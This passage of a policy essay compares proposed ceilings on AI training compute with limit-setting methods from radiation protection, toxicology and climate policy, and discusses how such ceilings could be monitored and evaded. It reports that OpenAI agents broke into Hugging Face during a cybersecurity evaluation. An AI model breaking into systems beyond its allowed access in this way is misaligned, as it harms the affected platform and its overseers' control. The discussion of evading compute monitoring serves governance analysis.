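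The NRC had issued no final rule by early December 2026. The executive order's deadline was 23 November, but a September schedule compiled in the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gives 17 February 2027. Public comments closed on 31 August, after Nieh (2026) refused Senator Patty Murray's request for more time.

### Deciding when to stop

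ICRP also began reviewing its whole system in 2021, and one of its task groups is studying how to judge whether a risk is tolerable and a precaution reasonable. ICRP's approach lets employers, workers and neighbours weigh local circumstances together. That can produce a better decision at a particular site, but a reactor designer cannot use it to work out in advance how thick a wall must be.

In *Modern Regulation for a New Nuclear Era*, Nieh fairly complains about an "open-ended expectation" of further reductions. If every dose carries some risk, an inspector can always ask for one more precaution, and a cautious company will spend too much on avoiding criticism. The vagueness also made ALARA easier to remove. The NRC only had to argue that nobody could say what the duty required, whereas raising the numerical limits would have meant defending a new number against evidence that it accepts.

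The NRC could have answered its own objection and kept the duty by requiring employers to adopt any measure that costs less than $520,000 per person-sievert avoided, and excusing them from anything more expensive. Inspectors and companies would still argue about cost estimates, but they would know when an employer had done enough.

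## 2023–2026: Proposed ceilings on AI training compute

The NRC complained that nobody could say in advance what ALARA required. A ceiling on training compute would avoid that problem, because a developer can calculate the size of a training run before starting it. Choosing the number is the hard part, and the ceilings that campaigners and researchers have proposed since 2023 vary by a factor of 1,000, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

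### The 2023 draft treaty and its successors

In 2023 Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a "Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence". It would forbid countries to develop, possess or use any AI system trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and would regulate systems above 10²¹. They treat compute as an imperfect proxy for capability, but the treaty text contains no argument for either figure. OpenAI had released GPT-4 that March, and outside estimates put its training compute at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so countries that joined would have had to withdraw a model many people were already using.

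The two expected their limit to go out of date as training methods improved, so governments would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review it. A new international agency could lift the ban if it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI safely.

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found thresholds between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ FLOP in the proposals they reviewed. Most of these thresholds mark the point where oversight begins. Tolga Bilge's draft would also allow only a joint international laboratory to train models above 10²³ FLOP and ban anyone from training one above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues would prohibit development above an "unacceptable" level of risk, but they don't give a number. Scholefield, Martin and Barten prefer to have national AI safety institutes audit large models and pause development when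 the risk is too high.

The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's SB 53 sets one of 10²⁶. Above these thresholds, developers take on duties such as assessing risks or reporting serious incidents. Neither law forbids a training run because of its size, and *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* likewise recommends using thresholds only as a filter that triggers further scrutiny.

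### Aguirre's 10²⁷

The physicist Anthony Aguirre proposed a much higher ceiling in the essay *Keep the Future Human*. In its *Appendixes* (Aguirre, 2025), he sets out an example with two limits, 10²⁷ FLOP for training a model and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for running one. A computer working at the second limit would reach the first in

10²⁷ / 10²⁰ = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days.

Developers would register any training run above 10²⁵ FLOP. Any cluster of chips that can perform 10¹⁸ FLOP per second would need regular permission from a remote authority to keep computing. A cluster just below that speed would take about 32 years to perform 10²⁷ FLOP, the proposed ceiling, so a developer could not reach the ceiling on a single unlicensed cluster.

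Aguirre counts more computation than usual. If a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one, the small model's total includes the computation that went into the larger one. Otherwise a developer could evade the ceiling by dividing the work between models. Aguirre does not count discarded failed trials.

The appendix gives no calculation for the 10²⁷ limit. Aguirre would let an international agency lower it as algorithms improve, or raise it if developers could offer something close to a proof of safety.

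### MIRI's 10²⁴

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that has long warned that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. Their draft agreement of November 2025 returns to the 2023 treaty's figure, and MIRI's explanation of the choice is more detailed than those given for the other proposals.

| Training run | Rule in MIRI's draft |
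|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Declared and approved in advance, and open to monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Post-training above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |

Post-training is the training a model receives after its first and usually largest stage. The draft limits it separately because people could keep using existing models, including those far above the ceiling, and developers could otherwise keep improving them. Under Article IV, a training run in the monitored range may go ahead if the international agency has not responded within 30 days, though the agency can extend the deadline. The agreement's executive council could exempt uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles by a two-thirds vote.

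MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* says that limiting capabilities directly would be preferable. It uses FLOP thresholds instead because developers can calculate FLOP before training a model, but they learn what the model can do only afterward, when it may be impossible to contain.

The team repeats the draft's statement that nobody knows what level of training compute is dangerous. Developers use "scaling laws", based on small experiments, to predict how much a larger run will reduce a model's loss, a measure of its errors in predicting text. MIRI sees two obstacles to deriving a ceiling from these laws. Nobody can reliably predict real-world abilities from a given loss, and the laws assume that algorithms and data stay the same, although both are improving quickly.

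MIRI concludes that the ceiling should be low because the threshold is unknown. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, when the driver should "slam on the brakes". MIRI also suspects that the threshold may be near. AI companies had begun to say they could not rule out that their models would substantially help novices develop biological or chemical weapons, and OpenAI was planning to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

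The fog argument is a good reason to stop at the current scale and not train larger models, but it does not justify going back to 10²⁴ FLOP. That limit is a small fraction of the compute developers had already used without, in MIRI's view, creating a model that was dangerous in the relevant sense. MIRI proposed such a low limit mainly because it was uncertain how far above current models the danger lies. It also expected the agreement to take one or two years to enter into force, and by then 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a more capable model than it does now.

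A higher threshold would be easier to enforce, since a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips is much easier to notice than one of 10²⁴ on 1,000 chips, but MIRI gave this little weight. The draft agreement would allow people to keep up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen chips would need 730 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, long enough that inspectors might notice. At that rate, they would reach 10²² in about a week. A small private cluster could therefore do runs that the agreement requires its owner to declare, and MIRI concedes that clusters of this size probably cannot be monitored reliably. It set the lower threshold at 10²² partly so that hobbyists would not cross it by accident.

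MIRI describes its numbers as a gamble that 10²⁴ FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence with the methods known when the agreement begins, and that 10²² FLOP is too little even with methods discovered illegally afterwards.

### The largest training runs

The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the research institute Epoch AI. The computation used to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

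| Proposal | Ceiling (FLOP) | Grok 4's training compute relative to the ceiling |
|---|---:|---:|
| Miotti and Wasil's treaty | 10²⁴ | 500 times |
| Bilge's treaty | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 20 times |
| Aguirre's example | 10²⁷ | half |
| MIRI's draft agreement | 10²⁴ | 500 times |

MIRI's ceiling is also lower than the compute used to train some models that were not quite at the frontier in 2025. DeepSeek-R1, from China, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and OpenAI's freely downloadable gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would cost around a million dollars, so the ban would affect many organisations besides the largest AI companies.

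These sizes are uncertain because companies often do not publish them. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI sometimes estimates the computation from a model's scores on standard tests. The estimate will be too high if the developer's methods are unusually efficient.

In early December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The figure includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Vladimir Nesov, who replied to the post, had previously guessed 3 × 10²⁶ for some of these models. He thinks the largest Claude models probably used more than 10²⁶, and that a bigger one, whose training Anthropic has delayed until January 2027,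 might take 1.5 × 10²⁷.

If that guess is right, the 2027 model would exceed Aguirre's ceiling. No training run with a published estimate from Epoch AI has done so. Most of the 2026 Claude models would have been under the ceiling by a factor of ten, at least if we count only the compute used in their own training.

backslashN called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that depend on monitoring computation. If developers need less computation than outsiders had supposed, a secret project can manage with a smaller cluster. Nesov replied that it depends on how much the more dangerous capabilities require. MIRI's draft is less exposed to this problem than Aguirre's, because 10²⁶ FLOP is still a hundred times its ceiling.

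### How quickly a fixed ceiling loosens

Algorithmic progress lets developers reach the same capability with fewer FLOP. Epoch AI compared 231 language models and found that the computation needed for a given performance had halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Over a year that is a reduction of

2^(12/8) = 2.8 times,

which people usually round to three. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also arrived at about three, from the falling price of using openly available models after allowing for cheaper hardware. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about four in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

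MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published a month after the draft agreement, gave a much higher estimate. Using models from 2023 to 2025, it fitted a line for each level of capability through the models that had reached that level with the least computation so far. The median of these lines showed the computation needed falling 16-fold each year, and an average weighted by judgement showed it falling 60-fold. The post's forecast for the following year was about 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

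The higher estimate includes post-training, which Epoch AI's leaves out. It also measures how fast the compute needed to match existing capabilities falls, which may be much faster than the frontier advances. It is the relevant rate for judging how soon a legal training run could equal today's best models, but not how soon one could surpass them.

| Yearly reduction in the FLOP needed | What 10²⁴ FLOP would be worth after one year | After two years | Time until 10²⁴ FLOP matches a present run of 5 × 10²⁶ |
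|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 times | 3 × 10²⁴ | 9 × 10²⁴ | 5.7 years |
| 4 times | 4 × 10²⁴ | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 4.5 years |
| 16 times | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁶ | 2.2 years |
| 20 times | 2 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²⁶ | 2.1 years |
| 60 times | 6 × 10²⁵ | 3.6 × 10²⁷ | 1.5 years |

The table assumes that improvements help equally at every scale, which may not be true. Under MIRI's timeline, the ceiling would take effect after one or two years. At the older rate of improvement, a training run at the ceiling would then be equivalent to roughly DeepSeek-R1's 2025 run after one year, or twice that after two. At 20-fold a year, two years would bring it close to Grok 4's. A ceiling that looks extremely strict beside the largest runs might therefore allow models about as capable as the best of 2025 by the time it took effect.

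For this reason Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better algorithms. Without that restriction, even threefold yearly progress would force inspectors to monitor ever smaller clusters, and eventually home computers. Some advances are also sudden. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, alone cut the computation needed about sevenfold. Scher and colleagues think research bans are normally a bad idea, but that this one could work because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

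The alternative is to keep lowering the ceiling. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, whom Scholefield and colleagues cite, have suggested revising compute thresholds as often as every couple of months. The yearly conference in the 2023 draft would be too slow if the 20-fold estimate is right.

### A survey of 166 experts

For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) invited 379 experts from government, business, universities and civil society to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Between September and October 2024, 166 of them took part.

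| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---:|
| Compute thresholds should not be used alone to decide that a system's risk is unacceptable | 1.20 |
| There should be capability thresholds | 1.13 |
| Compute thresholds should identify systems that need further scrutiny | 0.68 |
| Some thresholds should be defined by training compute | 0.28 |
| There should be a single compute threshold | −0.53 |

Of all the statements, the experts disagreed most about whether to define any thresholds by training compute. Respondents from companies leaned slightly against using compute to select systems for scrutiny (−0.17), while other respondents favoured it (0.79).

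The first result in the table counts against a ceiling, because a ceiling rules out models based on compute alone. But the survey did not ask about an emergency ban, or about what to do when nobody can measure the danger in advance. The experts preferred capability to compute as a basis for limits, but they also agreed strongly (1.21) that the limitations of current tests make capability thresholds hard to set and evaluate.

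### Limits on capabilities, traits or loss

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, would prohibit superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits. It has not become law. A ban on traits would not loosen as algorithms improve, but someone would have to decide whether a system has those traits. The magazine *Reason* objected that the bill would criminalise AI already in use.

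OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested in November 2026 that companies adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Each company would commit not to pass a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a set milestone. Kaplan (2026) responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which published Anthropic's own figures and welcomed work on shared measures, but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. A clear advantage of a loss limit over a FLOP limit is that a better algorithm that makes a model more accurate also brings it closer to the limit. But companies measure this loss before reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems, so the measurement doesn't reflect the abilities gained there.

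### The case against any ceiling

Some opponents reject the goal itself. The investor Marc Andreessen argued in a 2023 manifesto that slowing AI would lead to deaths that the technology could have prevented. Others think a shorter pause would be enough, because AI systems could soon do much of the research needed to make their successors safe. Scher and colleagues call it an irresponsible gamble to rely on this, since the systems doing the research might themselves be unsafe.

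They accept that their agreement would have serious drawbacks. The world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, and governments could abuse the power to monitor chips and researchers. They think avoiding even a 10% chance of human extinction justifies these drawbacks. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more, so most put it lower. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is one in 10,000 could reasonably decide that the drawbacks are too great.

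### The precedents the authors cite

None of these authors uses a number or a method from toxicology, radiation protection or climate policy to explain a ceiling. Scher and colleagues come nearest when they remark that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely than the one they fear. They use the comparison to argue that a 10% risk is intolerable, and do not calculate a ceiling from it.

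Their main precedents come from arms control. The notes to *Article IV* mention the Washington Naval Treaty, which named the ships to be scrapped, and the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, which limited each side to 6,000 deployed nuclear warheads. Aguirre models the international agency on the International Atomic Energy Agency. These treaties show how rivals can agree on a number and check compliance, but they are less useful for choosing a number for AI, because the negotiators already knew what a battleship or a warhead could do.

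The experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed were more open to borrowing from safety regulation. They mildly favoured basing acceptable levels of AI risk on those in other safety-critical industries (0.61), but agreed somewhat more strongly that such levels might not suit AI (0.82). Support was higher (0.90) for a rule closely related to ALARA, under which companies would keep reducing risks between the acceptable and unacceptable levels unless the cost was grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

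## What each practice would give as a compute ceiling

Several authors have applied risk limits from other industries to AI, though not to calculate a compute ceiling. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes a system of two limits used in many industries. Above the upper limit a risk is unacceptable, and between the two a company must make it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP, the British counterpart of ALARA). The paper would use training compute only to pick out models that need a closer look. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that AI companies mostly set limits on capabilities, whereas American aviation rules set a tolerable probability. A failure that would stop an aircraft from flying and landing safely may occur at most once in a billion flight-hours.

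The older practices can still produce a ceiling in FLOP if someone supplies the inputs. The ceilings worked out here are illustrations, not estimates of where danger begins.

### Dividing a run that seemed safe

A toxicologist would start from the largest training run that had done no observed harm. Suppose that is 10²⁶ FLOP. One factor of ten could allow for dangers that testers missed, and another for developers who get more out of the same computation:

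10²⁶ / (10 × 10) = 10²⁴ FLOP.

MIRI and the 2023 draft treaty proposed the same figure, but they did not derive it this way. Nobody has data to support either factor of ten.

If the ceiling has to last five years without revision, it also needs an allowance for algorithmic progress. At threefold a year the allowance is 3⁵, or 243, and the ceiling falls to

10²⁴ / 243 = 4 × 10²¹ FLOP.

The threefold rate may be too low. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a range of twofold to sixfold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold when post-training is included, with an 80% interval of twofold to fiftyfold. The last column of the table uses the chip speed implied by MIRI's figures.

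| Yearly progress | Five-year allowance | Ceiling (FLOP) | Time to reach it on one H100 chip |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 times | 32 | 3 × 10²² | 1 year |
| 3 times | 243 | 4 × 10²¹ | 48 days |
| 6 times | 7,776 | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 36 hours |
| 10 times | 100,000 | 10¹⁹ | 3 hours |
| 50 times | 310 million | 3 × 10¹⁵ | 3 seconds |

The lower rows probably overcorrect, because progress measured on the largest models may do less for a model trained under a low ceiling. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), most of the measured efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 may come from two innovations that help large runs more than small ones. In its experiments, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. But better data can help small models a great deal. Epoch AI describes a small language model that kept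 97% of a larger one's capabilities by learning from it, with about 3% of the computation. Aguirre's rule would rule out this way of staying under a ceiling, because it adds the larger model's computation to the smaller one's total.

The starting point is less well supported than the division. Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027. Even if none of them causes a catastrophe, the 3/n rule would exclude only a risk above 3/30, or 10% per model.

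Runs of this size have also probably done some harm. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. That was far from a catastrophe, so a treaty concerned only with extinction could still treat the run behind those agents as safe, but a toxicologist would not, because toxicology also counts adverse effects that aren't fatal.

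Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the incident fell outside regulation because the threshold was 10²⁶ FLOP, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). This suggests that the model involved took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Negotiators could start from a smaller run, such as 10²⁵ FLOP, or keep 10²⁶ and add the extra factor of ten that toxicologists use when even the lowest dose tested caused harm. Either choice gives a ceiling of 10²³ FLOP before any allowance for progress.

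### Choosing a tolerable probability

Radiation and cancer regulators chose a risk they could accept and calculated the dose that carried it. For AI, the nearest thing to a dose-response curve is what experts believe about the size of run at which catastrophe begins. Suppose those beliefs follow a bell curve on a scale of powers of ten, centred on 10²⁸ FLOP with a standard deviation of two powers of ten. One per cent of the curve lies more than 2.33 standard deviations below the centre, and 0.1% lies more than 3.09 below. The ceilings are

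1%: 28 − 2.33 × 2 = 23.3, or 2 × 10²³ FLOP

0.1%: 28 − 3.09 × 2 = 21.8, or 7 × 10²¹ FLOP.

Cutting the tolerable risk tenfold therefore lowers the ceiling about 34-fold. The effect depends on how unsure the experts are.

| Standard deviation (powers of ten) | Ceiling at 1% | Ceiling at 0.1% | Ratio |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 5 × 10²⁵ | 8 × 10²⁴ | 6 |
| 2 | 2 × 10²³ | 7 × 10²¹ | 34 |
| 3 | 10²¹ | 5 × 10¹⁸ | 200 |

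Stricter standards from other industries give absurdly low ceilings. Koessler and colleagues report that British nuclear regulators consider a member of the public's risk of death broadly acceptable if it is below one in a million per plant each year. On the middle curve, a one-in-a-million chance corresponds to 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which one H100 chip can perform in under an hour. Nobody's beliefs are precise enough to be reliable at such low probabilities.

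The calculation also ignores the runs that developers have already completed. If a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the size of Grok 4's, did no harm, experts should discard the part of the curve below it, about 26% of the total, and rescale the rest. The ceiling then becomes 5.6 × 10²⁶ for a tolerable risk of 1% and 5.05 × 10²⁶ for 0.1%. The choice of tolerable risk now hardly matters, and the ceiling is roughly the size of the largest run so far. That run may be larger than Grok 4's, since Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a New York Times figure of nearly 10²⁷ calculations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

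This seems to be the better calculation for the methods used in those runs. It doesn't justify repeating runs of that size with next year's methods. If methods improve tenfold in a year, the same reasoning would then give a ceiling of about 5 × 10²⁵. The calculation also assumes that the existing models will continue to do no serious harm.

A published curve would not remove the need for judgement. Epoch AI's *Direct approach interactive model* includes a distribution of the computation that advanced AI might require. Epoch AI thought its method gave an upper bound, so it shrank distances from 10²⁵ FLOP to 5/7 of their size on a logarithmic scale, which turns a requirement of 10³² FLOP into 10³⁰. The model estimates when AI will become advanced, but someone would still have to estimate how likely advanced AI is to cause a catastrophe.

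### Taking the cautious end of a range

The planetary boundaries group put its limits at the lower end of each zone of uncertainty. On the same bell curve, before discarding anything, the middle 90% runs from

28 − 1.645 × 2 = 24.7 to 28 + 1.645 × 2 = 31.3,

so the ceiling would be 10²⁴·⁷, or 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Grok 4's run was about 100 times larger. The boundary for CO2 was likewise below the existing level when the group published it.

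Taking the lower end of a range amounts to choosing a tolerable probability without stating it. The lower end of a 90% range leaves a 5% chance that danger starts below the ceiling. An 80% range leaves a 10% chance and gives a ceiling of 3 × 10²⁵, while a 95% range leaves a 2.5% chance and gives 10²⁴. The choice of range can move the ceiling by a factor of more than 20. The method's advantage is that experts who cannot agree on a full curve may still agree on a range.

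### A duty to stay below the ceiling

ALARA applies below an existing limit and does not set one. For a training run, "reasonably achievable" could mean taking any precaution, including training a smaller model, whose cost is proportionate to the harm it is expected to prevent.

Suppose a developer plans a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, at the ceiling, and estimates a 1% chance that criminals will use the model to do $1 billion of damage. The expected harm is $10 million. Outside testing would cost $1 million and cut the chance to 0.5%, which would avoid $5 million of expected harm. Halving the run would then cost $3 million in lost profit and cut the chance to 0.3%, avoiding another $2 million. A year's delay would cost $50 million and avoid another $1 million.

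Under ICRP's cost rule, the developer would pay only for the testing. Under ALARP, it could refuse a precaution only if the cost were "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. Halving the run costs 1.5 times what it saves, which is hardly gross disproportion, so the developer would have to train with 5 × 10²³ FLOP. It could refuse the delay, which costs 50 times what it saves. A regulator should state the ratio at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate. Otherwise companies would complain, as the NRC does about ALARA, that the duty has no clear stopping point.

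Weighing the cost of a precaution against the harm it prevents does not work for extinction. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers can argue that a system is safe, notes that even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe seems to carry infinite severity. It suggests that ALARP eases this problem. But if the harm is infinite, no precaution is disproportionate, and the developer must not train at all. The ALARP duty therefore works best for harms that people can price, alongside a ceiling that covers the rest.

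Regulators could also apply the duty to a whole company. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want to restrict the total computation that companies spend on making AI more capable. Their definition leaves out narrow safety work and counts doubtful cases as capability work, because they consider missing capability work worse than including too much. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a measure of how the company allocates its computation, which an inspector could compare from year to year. A company-wide duty would be harder to evade by splitting one large run into several small ones, but inspectors would have to judge the purpose of each project.

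### Converting a capability limit into FLOP

Climate scientists convert a temperature limit into tonnes of CO2. A similar formula could convert a limit on capability into a ceiling C:

log₁₀ C = log₁₀ C₀ + (L − W − G − aT) / s.

C₀ is the size of a reference run and W is the capability of the model it produced. L is the capability limit. G is the allowance for gains from post-training, a is the yearly gain from better methods at a fixed amount of computation, and T is the number of years the ceiling must last. The slope s, which corresponds to TCRE, is the capability gained from ten times as much computation.

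*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many tests on one capability scale and finds a median yearly gain, at fixed computation, of about 0.4 units. Assume that the limit is 1 unit above a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, that post-training adds 0.2, that a tenfold larger run adds 0.8, and that the ceiling lasts one year. Then

26 + (1 − 0.2 − 0.4) / 0.8 = 26.5, or 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The same paper's estimates of the yearly gain range from 0.1 to 1.6 units. The lowest estimate would give a ceiling of 7 × 10²⁶ and the highest a ceiling of 10²⁵.

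With this method, the ceiling at least has a stated purpose. To choose the limit L, Koessler and colleagues would decide how much risk is tolerable, then trace how a model might cause harm to find the capability at which the risk becomes too great. They would then act on that capability limit directly. Converting it to FLOP adds more error, but lets developers check before training whether a model is within the ceiling.

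In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki (2026) argues for comparing developers by a different unit, perplexity, which is an equivalent way of expressing loss. A limit on perplexity would need no allowance for algorithmic progress in the first stage of training, but it has its own measurement problems. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens (pieces of text) per word than OpenAI does, so its loss per token looks lower. Developers could also game the measure. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) observe that a model could be extremely capable without using the letter Z. Such a model would presumably predict ordinary text badly and so appear weaker than it was.

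### The results side by side

| Practice | Inputs needed | Illustrative ceiling (FLOP) | Most fragile assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide a run that seemed safe | A reference run, safety factors, a rate of progress | 10²⁴, or 4 × 10²¹ if it must last five years | That the reference run was safe |
| Choose a tolerable probability | A tolerable risk and a curve of expert belief | 2 × 10²³ at 1%, 7 × 10²¹ at 0.1%; about 5 × 10²⁶ if past runs count as harmless | The shape of the curve's lower tail |
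| Take the cautious end of a range | A range and how much of the curve it covers | 5 × 10²⁴ | The width of the range |
| Add a duty below the ceiling | A ceiling, costs, and estimates of the harm avoided | None of its own; half the ceiling in the example | That the harm has a finite price |
| Convert a capability limit | A capability limit, a slope, a rate of progress | 3 × 10²⁶ | That capability rises predictably with computation |

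The highest and lowest ceilings differ by a factor of more than 100,000, while those proposed by campaigners and researchers differ by a factor of 1,000. Much of the spread depends on whether existing large training runs count as evidence of safety. Someone who thinks they do will arrive at a ceiling near the present frontier, to be lowered as methods improve. Someone who sets a ceiling a hundred or more times lower must either doubt that evidence or want to leave room for progress that governments may fail to track.

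### Procedures that need no agreed number

Governments could copy much of how the older limits work, including a monitored band below the ceiling, without settling which calculation is right. Runs just below the band escape attention, so the band has to be wide enough that new methods cannot make them as capable as a run at the ceiling before the next review. If methods improve tenfold a year and reviews are yearly, the bottom of the band should be at most a tenth of the ceiling. MIRI's band, from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP, would be wide enough for two years at that rate. MIRI also suggests that monitors allow only algorithms that existed before the agreement, which would slow the growth in what developers can achieve with runs inside the band.

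Regular review matters more for compute than it did for radiation. If governments let the ceiling loosen by a factor of two between reviews, they would have to meet about every eight months at threefold yearly progress, every three and a half months at tenfold, and every two months at MIRI's 60-fold estimate.

Progress can also speed up between meetings. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) report that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68. OpenAI would take eleven months to cross that interval at the old rate and about seven weeks at the new one, so it could cross the whole interval between two yearly conferences. Governments could instead write a falling ceiling into the treaty and require a vote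 to stop it falling. A ceiling that halved every four months would offset eightfold yearly progress.

Anthropic has already lowered the compute threshold it recommends. IT之家 reports that the company described 10²⁶ FLOP as a starting point when it supported California's SB 53, but since June 2026 has recommended 10²⁵ for regulating large developers. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently.

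A standing scientific body, like ICRP for radiation, could recalculate the ceiling, but it would need data that companies now mostly keep to themselves. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations the same kind of access as its internal risk teams, and a treaty could require this of every large developer. In a survey by Schuett and colleagues, experts strongly rejected letting AI companies alone set thresholds (−1.43 on a scale from −2 to 2) and leaned against letting governments alone set them (−0.42). They agreed even more strongly that conflicts of interest can influence the process (1.54). A body that recommends numbers for governments to adopt would fit those answers.

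The treaty should also state who has to prove what before the ceiling rises. Pachocki's "common limits" roughly do this. The milestone for passing a limit could be a successor to today's practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Setting the milestone in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that its results were good enough. It is also more workable than requiring proof of safety, which no finite set of tests can supply.

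*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives a reason to put the burden of proof on whoever wants a higher ceiling. A model that took 10,000 chips or more to train can run on a few, and governments may be unable to verify that a developer has deleted every copy. A ceiling set too low delays useful models, but governments can raise it later. Lowering a ceiling that was too high will not remove a dangerous model that someone has already trained.

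The proof also needs a fixed baseline. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, many organisations judge a model by its marginal risk, the difference it makes compared with a baseline, and developers choose different baselines. If a developer may always compare a new model with its predecessor, ten models that each pass by adding only 0.1 percentage points of risk will together add one percentage point.

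## Where the precedents break down for compute

Exposure limits depend on assumptions that regulators seldom have to state, for example that a unit of exposure does the same harm every year and that a slight excess does only slight damage. Several of these are false or doubtful for compute. Some are also doubtful for the climate, so climate policy is often a better guide to limiting compute than toxicology or radiation protection.

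### A unit that grows stronger

A sievert does the same damage to the body today as it did in 1977. ICRP quadrupled its estimate for workers because researchers had learned more from the bomb survivors, not because radiation had changed. The effect of a FLOP does change. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b of 2025 took about as much computation to train as its GPT-3 of 2020, but Epoch AI reports that it scores far better on a test covering 57 subjects. If a sievert had tripled in strength every year, the yearly risk at ICRP's 1977 limit for workers would have risen within five years from 5 in 10,000 to

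0.0005 × 3⁵ = 0.12, or 12%.

One cause of the change is the reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that early versions did as well on three science and mathematics tests as if they had had about ten times as much pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), the new methods could let a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training match one that had cost $200 million and $2 million. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less computation than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 was better at many tasks. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to need more again, and the New York Times figure of nearly 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-6 Astra suggests it did. More computation still helps, but the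 amount used no longer reliably indicates which of two models is more capable.

Distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, weakens the link further. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 such examples. The method suits companies with few chips. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calculates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computation in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses MiniMax and two other Chinese companies of drawing more than 16 million exchanges from its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Aguirre's proposal would add the stronger model's computation to the weaker one's total, but inspectors cannot do that without knowing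 where the training data came from.

Developers and users can also use more computation during inference, when a model answers a question. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) gives a rule of thumb that ten times as much inference is worth about five times (10^0.7) as much pre-training. The table applies this rule to a model trained at MIRI's proposed ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Inference compared with normal | Equivalent training compute (FLOP) | Model trained with roughly that much |
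|---:|---:|---|
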